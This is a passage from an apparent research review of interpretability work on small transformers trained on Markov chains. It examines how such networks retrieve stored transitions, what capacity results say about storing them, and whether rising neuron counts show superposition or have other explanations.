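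When the designers of the name network trained a six-neuron network on the same task, it only partly used their mechanism. A couple of neurons gave evidence for famous names, as planned. Others formed pairs that gave evidence against mismatched names. For these pairs, each first name has its own score, such as +2 for Peyton, and the matching last name has the opposite score. The sum is zero for a real athlete and positive or negative for a mismatch, and each neuron in the pair detects one of the two signs.

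Two neurons of this kind can memorise any number of names, as long as no name belongs to two athletes. Networks with only two neurons learned the same solution, but reliably only from favourable starting weights or with extra help during training. The mechanism would not work for transitions, because it reveals only that two names match, not whose they are. But it shows that a network with too few neurons for a lookup table may find a shortcut that involves no superposition.

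### Computing every pair at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) covers a more general task, in which the network receives m on-or-off signals and has to compute the AND of every pair. With one neuron per pair, this takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons. For 64 chains and 10 states, m is 74 and there are 2,701 pairs, of which 640 are transitions.

Their construction, described earlier, needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the signals and is active only if at least two of them are on. In a layer of d neurons, the probability of a connection is p = (log m)²/√d, so about p²d, or (log m)⁴, neurons are connected to both signals of a given pair. The readout for the pair is the average of these neurons' activations. If both signals are on, all of these neurons are active, and the average is at least 1. If only one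 is on, a neuron is active only if it is also connected to another signal that is on. If neither is on, it must be connected to at least two other signals that are on.

Coincidences are rare if few signals are on at once, so the average stays close to zero when the correct value is zero. The error falls below a chosen value ε once d is about (log m)⁸/ε².

The proof assumes that the number of active signals stays below a fixed limit, that signals are strictly on or off, and that m is large. The last assumption matters here because, with m = 74 and natural logarithms, the formula for the connection probability p gives a value above 1 in any layer with fewer than 343 neurons, so it can't be used for a layer of 256. The construction still works at that size with a different p, as in the earlier example with p = 1/4, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

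The required width also depends on how the signals arrive. If each has its own input dimension, a width that is a power of log m is enough. If the signals overlap in the input, as more than 64 signals in a 64-dimensional stream must, the width grows roughly as √m. For deep networks, Hänni and colleagues insert layers that correct the accumulated errors, which brings the width to about m^(2/3). All three widths are far below the m²/2 of the obvious solution. The number of neurons that take part in one AND is about (log m)⁴, which grows slowly with the number of signals.

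They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights is very likely to allow the same readout. Being able to read a pair off the neurons is therefore not evidence that training stored it there or that later layers use it.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the all-pairs task, typically with 100 signals, 1,000 neurons and three signals on at a time. The networks learned a different solution from this construction. Each neuron's input weights took only two values, for example 0.1 for about three quarters of the signals and −0.25 for the rest, so every neuron read every signal.

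For any pair of signals, the neurons then fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight for both signals, class C has the negative weight for both, and classes B1 and B2 have one of each. The table shows their activations with a bias of 0.05 and no other signals on.

| First signal | Second signal | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
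| off | on | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | on | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND of the two signals. The other signals add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each class.

Every neuron contributes to every output, and the networks kept this dense design even when the layer was wide enough to give every pair its own neuron. The number of participating neurons therefore depends only on the width of the layer and doesn't indicate a shortage of neurons. Newgas attributes the dense design to the size of the errors. For a fixed number of active signals, the variance of the error falls as 1/d in the dense circuit but only as about 1/√d in the sparse one, which averages over far fewer neurons for each pair. The dense circuit appeared only when few signals were on. With ten or more of the 100 on at once,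 training began to favour cruder solutions.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network in which the inputs and outputs share dimensions as well as neurons. Each output gets a random code of about log m′ neurons, which they call an output channel, and the network routes both of that output's inputs to it. This works well for inputs that feed few outputs, but an input that feeds many gets its own code, as in the design by Hänni and colleagues. The complete network computes m′ ANDs without error if at most a constant number of inputs are on. It has a width of about √m′ log m′ and about m′(log m′)² parameters, both within logarithmic factors of the lower bounds.

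The boundary between few and many is the fourth root of m′, which is about five for the 640 transitions of 64 chains. Each chain feeds ten transitions and each state feeds 64, so both would need the second kind of code. At N = 2,048 the boundary is about 12, so the chains would use the first kind instead. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) reports that several small networks trained by gradient descent contain overlapping channels that share neurons. Together with Newgas's result, this suggests that training can produce either sparse or dense sharing, depending on the task.

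### From facts to rows

The designs above rely on a later threshold, which the last MLP layer lacks because its neurons have to write the row directly. Networks that store facts are closer to this case. A fact links an input, such as a country, to one answer, such as its capital, and the network has stored the fact if the right answer gets the highest score. Interference causes an error only if it raises a wrong answer's score above the right one's.

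Nichani and colleagues prove that an MLP of width m in a d-dimensional stream can store F facts if m × d exceeds F by a logarithmic factor. With suitable weights, the output for an input x is approximately

$$\sum_{x'} u_{f(x')}\, (e_x \cdot e_{x'})^k$$

where $e_x$ is the vector of the input and $u_{f(x')}$ that of the answer to input x′. Every stored answer enters the sum, weighted by how much its input overlaps with the current one, and the power k suppresses small overlaps. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/8, so with k = 3 a wrong answer has a weight of about 1/512, against 1 for the right one.

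A further theorem deals with facts that have two parts, a subject and a relation, such as a country and "capital". Attention adds the two vectors, and the MLP converts the sum into the answer. The MLP can do this once m × d exceeds the number of subject–relation pairs, again up to logarithmic factors. A chain and a state would be the equivalent of a subject and a relation. (The theorem assumes that different relations never have the same answer, whereas all the rows of a Markov chain use the same ten states.)

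Sums are harder to tell apart than random vectors because two transitions that share a chain or a state overlap by about 1/2. At N = 64, each transition shares a chain or a state with 72 others. If their rows are unrelated, then at k = 3 their combined interference is about as large as the signal, while at k = 6 it is only 13% as large.

In the experiments, the number of facts that trained transformers could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to their total number of parameters. For a set of 1,024 facts, MLP and attention weights could replace each other. Capacity therefore depends on the number of parameters, and a layer's width must be roughly the number of facts divided by d. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) reports that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent also reaches a capacity of about m × d in some settings.

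More recent constructions reduce the logarithmic factors. Dugan and colleagues compare the guarantees for F facts with F possible answers. Using one neuron per fact takes F neurons and about F × d parameters. The construction by Nichani and colleagues takes about F(log F)¹² parameters. The one by Dugan and colleagues takes F log F, the theoretical minimum, if the answers are well separated. It compresses the answers to about log F dimensions, has the neurons output the compressed version, and expands that with a linear map. In practice, MLPs trained by gradient descent needed about one-twentieth as many parameters as this construction, so the formulas are a better guide to how the size grows than to the size itself.

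Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, reach the same growth rate by studying the margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of its closest competitor. For gated layers whose inputs and answers point in random directions, the smallest margin satisfies

$$\gamma_{\min} \ge 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m\,d}}$$

for some constant C. The 1 is the signal, and the other term is the interference from all the other facts. In a layer with m = 256 and d = 64, the interference term is 0.5 × C for 640 facts and 3.5 × C for 20,480. The constant decides where exactly the layer is full, but the larger number is clearly much harder to accommodate.

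Garcia and colleagues put trained MLPs into transformer blocks and found that recall stayed poor until the margin was clearly positive, because attention gives the MLP a slightly wrong input. A Markov network has a similar problem early in a sequence, when several chains are still plausible, so it would need some spare capacity.

These capacities probably all overstate how many transitions a layer can hold. Naming the most likely of ten next states takes at most 3.3 bits, while an accurate row takes 23. Interference is also worse than the formula assumes. The formula divides by d because random answers in 64 dimensions are almost perpendicular, but the logits of a row vary in only nine dimensions. As a rough guide, replacing d with 9 raises the interference term for 640 items from 0.5 × C to 1.3 × C.

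None of these results sets a lower limit on the number of participating neurons. In the designs, that number stays constant, grows logarithmically, or equals the full width of the layer from the start.

| Design | What the result limits | Neurons that take part in one item |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Width | 1 |
| One neuron per current and next state | Width, and dimensions of the stream | 10 |
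| Binary code for chains and states | Width | 4 log₂ N |
| Hänni and colleagues | Width | About (log m)⁴ |
| Adler and Shavit, output channels | Parameters and width | About log m′ |
| Newgas, trained networks | No formal bound | All |
| Nichani and colleagues, Garcia and colleagues | Parameters | Nearly all |

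## How does the network retrieve a stored transition, and when does it run out of room?

The networks with 4 and 64 chains end up using pair retrieval, in which the network identifies the chain behind the sequence and then produces that chain's row for the current state. Gibson and colleagues traced both parts of this algorithm through a network of the same size as the original. They trained it for a million steps on sequences of 256 states, half as long as those of Park and colleagues, and picked every chain equally often.

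### From pairs of states to a task vector

During pair retrieval, the first attention layer looks back one position, so each position holds the current state and the one before it. The first MLP turns this pair into a vector λ, the pair encoding. The second attention layer then averages the encodings of all the pairs so far:

$$\varphi_t = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{s=2}^{t} \lambda(x_{s-1}, x_s)$$

Gibson and colleagues call this average the task vector, where a "task" means predicting one particular chain. The last MLP, written ψ, combines the task vector with the current state and produces the prediction:

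$$\hat p_t = \psi(x_t, \varphi_t)$$

The last MLP receives the current state through the first MLP's output at the same position, and this input changes with every step. The other input, the task vector, works as a label for the chain because it approaches a fixed value for each chain as the sequence grows. For chain n, this value is the average of the pair encodings, weighted by how often the chain produces each pair. The scatter around it halves when the sequence becomes four times as long.

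The pair encoding has to be nonlinear, because averaging a linear encoding leaves only the single-state counts. Suppose the encoding were the sum of a vector $u_i$ for the earlier state and a vector $v_j$ for the later one. In both rain-rain-snow-snow-rain and rain-snow-rain-snow-rain, each state comes first in two of the four pairs and second in two. The average is therefore $(u_{rain} + u_{snow} + v_{rain} + v_{snow})/2$ for both sequences, although the weather tends to last in the first and changes every day in the second. A neuron that fires only when both states are rain distinguishes them, since its average activation is 1/4 of the maximum in the first sequence and zero in the second. Attention only takes weighted sums of its inputs (apart from the normalisation before it), so an MLP between the two attention layers has to compute the pair encoding.

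An experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that this step limits the network early in training. They gave every transition between two states its own token, so each pair had a separate vector from the start. The network then no longer went through the stage of single-state retrieval that normally precedes pair retrieval.

The attention maps also fit the circuit. In a network with 64 chains and one attention head per layer, the second layer attended mostly to the positions after earlier visits to the current state during the period when the network used pair inference. By the time pair retrieval had taken over, the second layer again attended almost evenly to the whole sequence. The first layer still attended to the previous state, and now partly to the current one.

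### Evidence for the circuit

Attention maps show which positions a layer attends to, but not whether the prediction depends on them. Gibson and colleagues therefore used the ablation method described earlier to cut each of the 23 connections between components, one at a time. They kept the connections whose removal changed the predictions most, cut all the others at once, and then adjusted the selection. In a network with 32 chains, the remaining circuit reproduced the predictions reasonably well, and removing any of its connections made them worse.

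For 64 and 128 chains, the same circuit no longer reproduced the predictions well, and the network needed considerably more connections. This matters for the neuron counts because N = 64 is the main case in which the network uses retrieval but has too few neurons to give each transition its own. The simple circuit may leave out part of how that network stores its rows.

In a second experiment, Gibson and colleagues tested the task vector directly by saving the output of the second attention layer on a sequence from chain A and inserting it while the network processed a sequence from chain B. The network then predicted the next state from chain A's row for the current state in the chain B sequence. The swap also worked in the networks with 64 and 128 chains, so the task vector determines the chain there too, despite the extra connections. During single-state retrieval, swapping the output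 of the first attention layer had a similar effect.

They also estimated how much information the task vector carries about the chain. Identifying one of N equally likely chains takes log₂ N bits, or 7 bits for 128 chains, and the estimate rose towards this maximum during training. They calculated it from the first MLP's recorded output for each of the 100 possible pairs, not from recorded task vectors. To work out how the averages of these outputs would vary after 128 states, they treated the pairs as independent draws and the averages as normally distributed. They left N = 64 out of the plot because its estimate fell late in training, which they think was probably an artefact of the method.

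A vector can represent the chain itself, or it can record the pair frequencies, from which the last MLP works out the chain. To tell these apart, Gibson and colleagues trained linear readouts to recover either the chain or the pair frequencies, both from the network's own task vectors and from vectors optimised for each purpose. The readouts recovered the chain better from the network's vectors than from those optimised for pair frequencies, as long as N was not too large for the width of the residual stream. They never recovered the pair frequencies better from the network's vectors than from those optimised for identifying the chain. The network therefore does most of the work of identifying the chain before the last MLP, which mainly has to convert a chain and a state into a row.

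### A race between two circuits

Below the first threshold, near 94 chains, the network goes straight from single-state inference to retrieval, while above it the network goes through pair inference before retrieval. The boundary is sharp. When Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with 94 chains from different starting weights, some formed the inference circuit early and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

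Their explanation treats the prediction as a mixture of two circuits, a and b:

$$\hat p = \theta\, p_a + (1-\theta)\, p_b$$

Training increases θ when circuit a gives the true next state a higher probability than circuit b does. The weights also scale each circuit's learning signal. If θ is 0.9, circuit b's signal is multiplied by only 0.1. An early lead therefore grows, even if the other circuit would eventually predict better.

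The number of chains affects only one side of this race. Memorising takes longer with more chains, whereas pair inference appears after about the same number of steps at any N above the threshold. Gibson and colleagues explain this timing with a simplified network without MLPs, trained on an unlimited supply of chains. Two numbers control its progress: δ, how strongly the first attention layer prefers the previous state, and β, how strongly the second layer looks for earlier visits to the current state. Both start at zero and at first grow at the rates

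$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_L}{3L}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F}{3L}$$

where t is training time, L is the length of the sequences, $H_L$ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L, and I and F are positive constants that depend on how the chains are drawn. F is 9/110, or about 0.08, for ten states. It reflects the fact that a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return after two steps to the state it came from. When β and δ reach about 1, the loss drops steeply, which explains the abrupt switch.

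None of these quantities depends on a particular list of training chains. But the predicted dependence on sequence length did not hold when Gibson and colleagues used rotary position encoding, which the full network also uses. The theory therefore explains why the switch is sudden better than it predicts when the switch occurs.

Gibson and colleagues tested the race between memorisation and the inference circuit in the full network with two interventions. In the first, they cut the learning signal for attention to the previous state by 90%, without changing what the network computes at any given moment. This made the inference circuit form more slowly and roughly doubled the threshold. In the second, they added a learned vector to the last MLP's input that identified which chain had produced the sequence. This sped up memorisation and raised the threshold about tenfold, to around 900 chains.

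The first intervention is clearer evidence for a race because it leaves the network's capacity unchanged. The second adds 64 trainable numbers for every chain, and a chain's transition matrix has only 90 free probabilities. The added vector could store much of that matrix, so the intervention may relieve a shortage of capacity as well as save time. For the same reason, the tenfold increase doesn't show that 256 neurons can hold the rows of 900 chains without the added vectors.

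Researchers had disagreed about whether speed or capacity determines this transition. Nguyen and Nallamala (2025) argued for speed in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. Gibson and colleagues conclude that both matter, at different values of N.

### Where memorisation ends

Above the first threshold, retrieval has to replace a circuit that already predicts well. Gibson and colleagues measured how long this takes, from the appearance of pair inference until the training loss falls below that of ideal pair inference. Only a network that has memorised something about its chains can reach such a loss. The waiting time τ grew with N, and they fitted it with

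$$\tau \propto (N_2 - N)^{-\gamma}, \qquad N_2 \approx 7{,}000, \qquad \gamma \approx 2$$

At N₂, the upper threshold, the waiting time becomes infinite. Nobody can observe an infinite wait, so the estimate of N₂ depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In the formula, most of the rise occurs close to the threshold. Ignoring an offset in the fit, the wait is only about 1.5 times as long at 2,048 chains as at 1,024, but 36 times as long at 6,000.

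A second estimate is based on individual chains. Gibson and colleagues counted a chain as memorised if the network's loss on its sequences was at least 0.001 nats below that of ideal pair inference. They chose this margin because the loss fluctuates by about that much in networks trained on unlimited chains, where memorisation is impossible. The share of memorised chains rose along an S-shaped curve during training, and they extended each curve to its final level. By this projection, a network trained on more than roughly 256 chains would memorise only some of them even at the end of training. The final share falls as the number of chains grows, and extending this decline in a straight line gives a share of zero at about 5,000 chains.

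The margin makes "memorised" a weak condition. By a rough calculation, a predictor given every row from the start would beat ideal pair inference by about 0.2 nats per prediction, averaged over 256 states. Having to identify the chain adds at most ln N nats to the loss of ideal retrieval over the whole sequence, or about 0.03 per prediction with 5,000 chains. A chain can therefore count as memorised when the network achieves less than 1% of the possible gain.

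The network probably runs out of room for accurate storage long before 7,000 chains, where there would be about 19 free probabilities for every weight in the last MLP. By the earlier count, the number of free probabilities equals the number of weights at about 364 chains. Memorisation becomes partial not far from that point, though the agreement could be accidental. Between 364 and 7,000 chains, an average over transitions mixes rows that the network has stored with rows that it has not, which would complicate any count of neurons per transition.

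Both estimates also depend on sequence length, because they compare the network with pair inference. Park and colleagues use 512-state sequences, which give pair inference more counts to work with, so memorising helps less. The upper threshold may therefore be lower in their setting, and it is less certain that their network with 2,048 chains would ever switch to retrieval.

Gibson and colleagues built a reduced network to find out which part of the circuit sets the limit. It gives the first MLP each pair of states directly, takes a plain average of the encodings, and passes the average to the last MLP along with the current state. They then searched for the largest N at which this network could beat ideal pair inference on its training chains within 400,000 steps.

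- **Encoder:** a second hidden layer in the first MLP made almost no difference.
- **Task vector:** the limit grew roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions, up to about 100.
- **Decoder:** a second hidden layer in the last MLP raised the limit from about 100 chains to between 1,000 and 10,000.

They conclude that encoding the pairs is fairly easy and that converting a task vector into the right row is the main bottleneck. They varied only the depth of the two MLPs and kept their widths fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how the limit depends on the number of neurons.

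The reduced network also predicts absolute numbers poorly. The full transformer has only one hidden layer in its last MLP, and the reduced network with one hidden layer handled about 100 chains, far fewer than 7,000. The additional connections the full network uses at N = 64 and 128 might explain some of the difference.

The same circuit can also perform pair inference. Ten states form 100 possible pairs. With a task vector of about 100 dimensions and enough chains, the reduced network learned to read the transition probabilities from the vector. With few chains, it memorised even when the vector could hold all the pair frequencies. A full transformer with its second attention layer restricted to averaging behaved similarly once its residual stream had about 100 dimensions. At 64 dimensions, pair inference relies on the other circuit, which looks up earlier visits to the current state.

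### Wider networks

Park and colleagues varied the network and the chains and recorded when pair inference appeared at some point in training.

| Change from the main experiment | Fewest chains with pair inference |
|---|---|
| None | 64 |
| 16 neurons in each MLP instead of 256 | 32 |
| 1,024 neurons in each MLP | More than 64 |
| Learned position vectors instead of rotary encoding | 256 |
| Residual stream of 256 dimensions instead of 64 | 1,024 |
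| Two states per chain instead of ten | Almost none up to 2,048 |

Widening the residual stream had the largest effect of any change to the network, but it changes several things at once. The task vector gets four times as many dimensions, each MLP grows to 1,024 neurons, and the number of weights per MLP rises 16-fold. The threshold also rises 16-fold. This match is weak evidence for a law of capacity, because Park and colleagues tested only powers of two and the table concerns the first threshold, which depends on speed. They suggest that retrieval appears faster in a larger network and so prevents pair inference from taking over. The result for learned position vectors is also consistent with this explanation, since these vectors probably make it harder to attend precisely to the previous state.

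How networks of different widths compare depends on the training budget. When Park and colleagues trained every network for 10,000 steps, larger networks seemed better at generalising to new chains. They then compared seven widths from 32 to 256 dimensions using the same estimated computation for each, which gives small networks many more steps. Larger networks no longer had an advantage in generalising, and they kept using retrieval up to higher N.

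The two-state chains are weaker evidence than they seem that the network retrieves rather than infers when there is less to store. Each chain has only two free probabilities to store, instead of 90, so 2,048 chains cover the possible pairs densely. Almost any new chain therefore has a near neighbour in the training set, and retrieving that neighbour gives nearly the same prediction as inference.

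Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, explored a wider range, with residual streams of 8 to 512 dimensions and 1 to 10,000 training chains. Their chains had 30 states, and most transitions concentrated their probability on a few next states. They trained the networks for 10,000 steps, then tested them on new chains. With few training chains, the networks memorised, and the widest did so most strongly. With many, wide networks learned to infer the transitions from the sequence. Narrow networks neither memorised nor inferred transitions well.

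Width thus helps inference as well as memory, at least up to a point. The third outcome persisted up to 32 dimensions, and Lepage and colleagues connect this with the number of states. The inference circuit has to keep the current and previous states separate in the residual stream, and 32 dimensions leave little room for two sets of 30 states. Two sets of ten fit easily, which may be why small networks did so well at inference in Park and colleagues' experiments.

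In the networks that memorised, attention was uniform over the whole sequence, consistent with averaging evidence into a task vector. The short training limits the comparison at large N, because some networks that had learned inference might have returned to retrieval with more training.

Lepage and colleagues also produced inference from a single chain by relabelling its 30 states at random for every sequence. The network then handled new chains about as well as one trained on a new chain for every sequence. Relabelling can turn one transition matrix into as many as 30! different ones, so the number of separate chains in the data is not always a good measure of its diversity.

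### Where could superposition sit?

In the circuit, chains might share space in the task vector, and transitions might share neurons in the last MLP.

The task vector has 64 dimensions, so 128 chains cannot each have their own dimension. Chains probably start sharing dimensions well before that, because at most 32 directions contained 90% of the variation in the pair encodings in the networks for which Gibson and colleagues plotted the information estimate. Chains meet the main condition for dense packing, since only one chain produces any given sequence. Such packing would allow the limit to grow exponentially with the size of the task vector, as it does in the reduced network. Packing cannot be the whole explanation, because a deeper decoder raised the limit about tenfold without changing the size of the task vector.

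The codes for the chains are more constrained than the feature directions in the toy models. Each chain's average task vector is a weighted sum of the same 100 pair encodings, with that chain's pair frequencies as weights. The frequencies must add up to one, and each state must occur equally often as the first and second member of a pair, which leaves 90 free numbers. The pair frequencies of up to 91 random chains are therefore linearly independent, and a suitable encoding could place their task vectors anywhere. With more chains, some task vectors determine the others. The first threshold is near 94, but its similarity to 91 has no known significance. Even with 91 or fewer chains, an encoding that moved the task vectors of similar chains far apart would also amplify the random variation between sequences.

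Gibson and colleagues did not measure the angles or interference between chain codes. Their linear readout of the chain comes closest to a test, because superposition requires a decoder that can recover every item. But they report its performance only relative to other task vectors, which doesn't show how often the readout confuses one chain with another.

In the last MLP, each item is a combination of a chain and a state, so 64 chains give 640 items. A neuron might respond to chain 17 in state 3. If the task vectors of other chains overlap with that of chain 17, they also partly activate this neuron unless its bias suppresses them. This overlap could therefore increase the number of active neurons per transition, even if the MLP has more neurons than it needs. In that case, adding dimensions to the residual stream might make the code more local, while adding neurons might not.

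Existing experiments vary these two kinds of room separately, in different networks. Gibson and colleagues varied the size of the task vector in the reduced network with the MLP widths fixed, and Park and colleagues varied the number of neurons with the residual stream fixed at 64 dimensions. Both changes affected memorisation. Neither group reports how many neurons took part in a transition before and after the change, and Gibson and colleagues treat the last MLP as a single block throughout.

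## Does a rising neuron count show superposition?

Park and colleagues reason from the fixed width of the MLP layer to the way the network stores its transitions. In steps, the argument is:

1. The last MLP layer has 256 neurons, however many chains the training data contain.
2. The network still predicts well when N is large.
3. A network that predicts by retrieval must store all 10 × N transitions.
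4. If each transition had its own neuron, the number of neurons would have to grow in proportion to N.
5. The network therefore represents each transition across several neurons, which other transitions also use.

The reconstruction curves then serve as support, because rebuilding a row takes more neurons when N is larger. Park and colleagues call the effect "akin to" superposition and describe their whole analysis of the network's internals as preliminary.

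Steps 2 and 3 don't always apply to the same network. According to the passage, predictions should need a complex combination of neurons because networks rely less on retrieval as N grows. But a network that relies less on retrieval also has less to store. The argument only works if the network has too few neurons and still relies on retrieval.

### The best case: 64 chains

The network with 64 chains is such a case. It ends training with pair retrieval, and it has 640 transitions but only 256 neurons, so at least 384 transitions can't have a dedicated neuron. Two transitions also can't both rely on the same single neuron, because its output vector is fixed and the activation only scales it. Leaving aside the other routes to the readout, the ten states would then rank in the same order in both rows, which happens with two random rows about once in 3.6 million. Most of the 640 transitions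 therefore need at least two neurons.

This assumes, with good reason, that the last MLP layer writes the rows. During pair retrieval, the second attention layer delivers a code for the chain. A random row isn't the sum of a part for the chain and a part for the state, so a nonlinear step has to combine the two, and the last MLP is the only such step left before the final normalisation and the softmax. The extra connections that Gibson and colleagues found at N = 64 leave some doubt, since the model may start combining chain and state earlier.

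The case for shared neurons at N = 64 thus rests on dividing 640 by 256 and does not depend on the reconstruction curves. The curves add an estimate of how many neurons each transition uses, but that number need not rise under superposition. In the random-connection code described earlier, each transition uses about 16 neurons at any N, and in the networks that Newgas trained, every neuron contributed to every output from the start. The count could also rise without superposition, as the rest of this section explains.

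### Networks that have stopped storing rows

At N = 2,048, the network uses pair inference, so step 3 fails. It may store few transitions or none, in which case there is nothing to put in superposition.

Pair inference doesn't require an MLP. The simplified network that Gibson and colleagues used to explain the sudden appearance of this algorithm has only attention layers, yet it learned to predict from pair counts. It outputs the observed shares of next states directly as probabilities. The full transformer passes its logits through a softmax, so they need to be closer to the logarithms of those shares. Suppose three next states have followed the current one in 40%, 10% and 1% of cases. The logits must differ by 1.4 between the first two and by 2.3 between the last two, although the shares differ by 0.3 and 0.09.

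The last MLP could plausibly bend the scale in this way. Doing so would involve many neurons on every input, because all ten states have a share, and the same neurons would serve every chain. Nobody has shown that the network does this. The example shows only that broad activity at N = 2,048 is unsurprising even if the layer stores no rows.

Park and colleagues caution that a network that infers may still store some training rows, because networks generally pass through a retrieval phase first. This concern is weak at N = 2,048, where the network went directly from single-state inference to pair inference.

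The step from 64 to 2,048 chains therefore changes both the number of transitions and the algorithm. A comparison within the N = 64 run would separate them, because that network moves from pair inference to retrieval while its chains and neurons stay the same. The neuron count should fall during this change if it depends on the algorithm, and stay about the same if it depends only on the number of transitions. Park and colleagues report no reconstruction curves for the intermediate checkpoints.

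### Spare copies and accidental sharing

Several neurons might take part in a transition because they all do the same job. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe six neurons, in six layers of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing all six changed the prediction drastically, with a median KL divergence of 4.99, whereas removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Yet removing any one of the six also did almost no damage, a pattern Shilov and colleagues call redundant voting.

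Redundancy is a poor explanation for a rising count, however, because it requires spare neurons. With 4 chains there are 6.4 neurons per transition, enough for copies, but with 64 chains there are only 0.4. If copies were the main reason several neurons take part, the count should fall as N grows. Copies could still inflate the count at small N and hide part of a real rise.

Random subsets of neurons can also show redundancy. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that in wide networks, a random subset of the last hidden layer's neurons can make the prediction by itself. The gap between its test error and the limit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons, just as uncertainty shrinks when repeated measurements are averaged. If the Markov networks followed the same law, that would show that many neurons carry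 similar information, but it wouldn't rule out superposition, because the readout in the dense circuits that Newgas found also averages over many noisy neurons, and its typical error shrinks at the same rate.

Neurons can also come to share transitions by accident, as Lecomte and colleagues describe in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* Their longer research report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a small network that copies its input, with one active feature at a time and a penalty on the total size of the activations. The benefit of representing a feature strengthens each of the feature's weights in proportion to the weight's size, while the penalty weakens them all by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish until a single neuron represents the feature, usually the one that happened to match it best at the start.

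Sometimes the same neuron wins two features. If their weights have opposite signs, the final ReLU keeps them apart, and the arrangement survives training. If the signs are equal, the features interfere and at least one of them loses the neuron. With T features and m neurons, each of the T(T − 1)/2 pairs meets in the same neuron with probability 1/m, and half of these meetings have opposite signs. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore

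$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{T(T-1)}{2m} \approx \frac{T^2}{4m}$$

Experiments confirmed the formula fairly closely, including its constant. With 256 neurons, it gives between one and two shared neurons for the 40 transitions of 4 chains, and about 25 for the 160 transitions of 16 chains. The formula no longer applies at N = 64, where the neurons run out.

A commenter on the report objected that the effect probably depends on features never being active together. Transitions are never active together, so this objection doesn't weaken the comparison. However, the effect also uses opposite signs, which does weaken the comparison because GeLU neurons can't have strongly negative activations. Some other signal would have to distinguish two transitions that share a neuron.

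Accidental sharing increases the number of features per neuron but leaves the number of neurons per feature at one. It could therefore explain why a neuron serves unrelated transitions even at small N, but not why rebuilding a transition takes more neurons as N grows. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each competing cause contributes to polysemanticity, so it is unknown how much of it is accidental in any trained network.

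### Rows built from shared parts

Composition, in which features such as a colour and a shape combine to describe an item, is a more serious rival explanation because it can produce a real rise in the number of participating neurons. Olah argues that composition and superposition both draw on a layer's limited capacity. A layer of m on-or-off neurons has 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, the layer needs 2^n patterns to tell the combinations apart, so n can't exceed m. If only one item occurs at a time, the layer can represent up to 2^m different items. A layer therefore can't represent that many separate items and also let them combine freely.

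Whether the network with 64 chains uses superposition depends on what one counts as a feature. Shi and colleagues measure superposition by the packing degree, the number of features with overlapping directions that one decoder can recover, divided by the number of dimensions. The packing degree can exceed 1 only if directions overlap. It could reach 2.5 for the 256 neurons if the features are the 640 transitions, but it can't exceed 0.29 if the features are the 64 chains and ten states, because there are only 74.

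The choice can even determine whether a single code counts as superposition. Suppose that 74 neurons represent the chains and states, one neuron each, and each of the 640 transitions turns on the two neurons for its chain and state. Each chain and each state has its own direction, so there is no superposition if those are the features. But transitions that share a chain or a state have overlapping directions, and a ReLU decoder can recover any transition by adding its two neurons' activations and subtracting 1. With transitions as the features, the packing degree is 640/74, or about 8.6.

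The last MLP layer can't use this particular code, since it would produce rows that split into a chain part and a state part. The layer could instead build its rows from smaller pieces. In the earlier design with one neuron for each combination of a current and a next state, ten neurons write each row, and each has a clear meaning. For example, one neuron represents how strongly the current chain favours state 7 after state 3. A network that used a lookup table at N = 4 and this design at N = 64 would go from one neuron per transition to ten without any superposition in the layer.

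In the residual stream, however, some codes for chains or states would have to overlap at N = 64, because the design needs 74 independent directions and the stream has only 64 dimensions. The Markov network could combine superposition of chains in the stream with composition in the MLP. Olah describes a similar mixture, also taken from Thorpe, in which objects are combinations of a colour and a shape, but the colours share neurons with each other, as do the shapes.

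### Why ten neuron outputs can be enough

The rows also limit what a neuron count can show. By Carathéodory's theorem, any ten-state row that averaging neuron outputs can produce needs at most ten of those outputs, suitably weighted.

The proof removes outputs one at a time. Ten-state rows have nine free numbers, and with any eleven points in a nine-dimensional space, we can move weight from some to others without changing the average. We keep moving weight until some output has none left, drop that output, and repeat until ten remain. In the earlier three-state example, moving the weight of neurons B and C to A and D is one such step.

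The network adds logits instead of averaging distributions, but the limit is almost the same because only nine directions of the logits matter. If some combination of output vectors, weighted by positive activations, gives the required logits, then a combination of at most nine does too, ignoring the final normalisation. Having to combine neurons to write the rows can therefore explain a rise from one neuron to about ten, but not a continuing rise with N.

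The theorem applies only if the row is within the range that averages of the outputs can reach and the weights in the average can be chosen freely. An average can't give a state a higher probability than the most confident output does. At N = 2,048, even the outputs that best match a row are nearly uniform, so averaging them can't reproduce a strongly peaked row. The weights are the network's activations, which depend on the chain and the state through fixed keys. A real layer may use many more than ten neurons because it can't set ten activations independently for each of 640 transitions.

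A count of 50 neurons on a reconstruction curve thus reflects how the layer computes its activations, and possibly the order in which one adds the neurons. It doesn't show that the row required 50 outputs. A count of ten is also compatible with a compositional code in which every neuron has a single meaning.

### What isolated neuron outputs can hide

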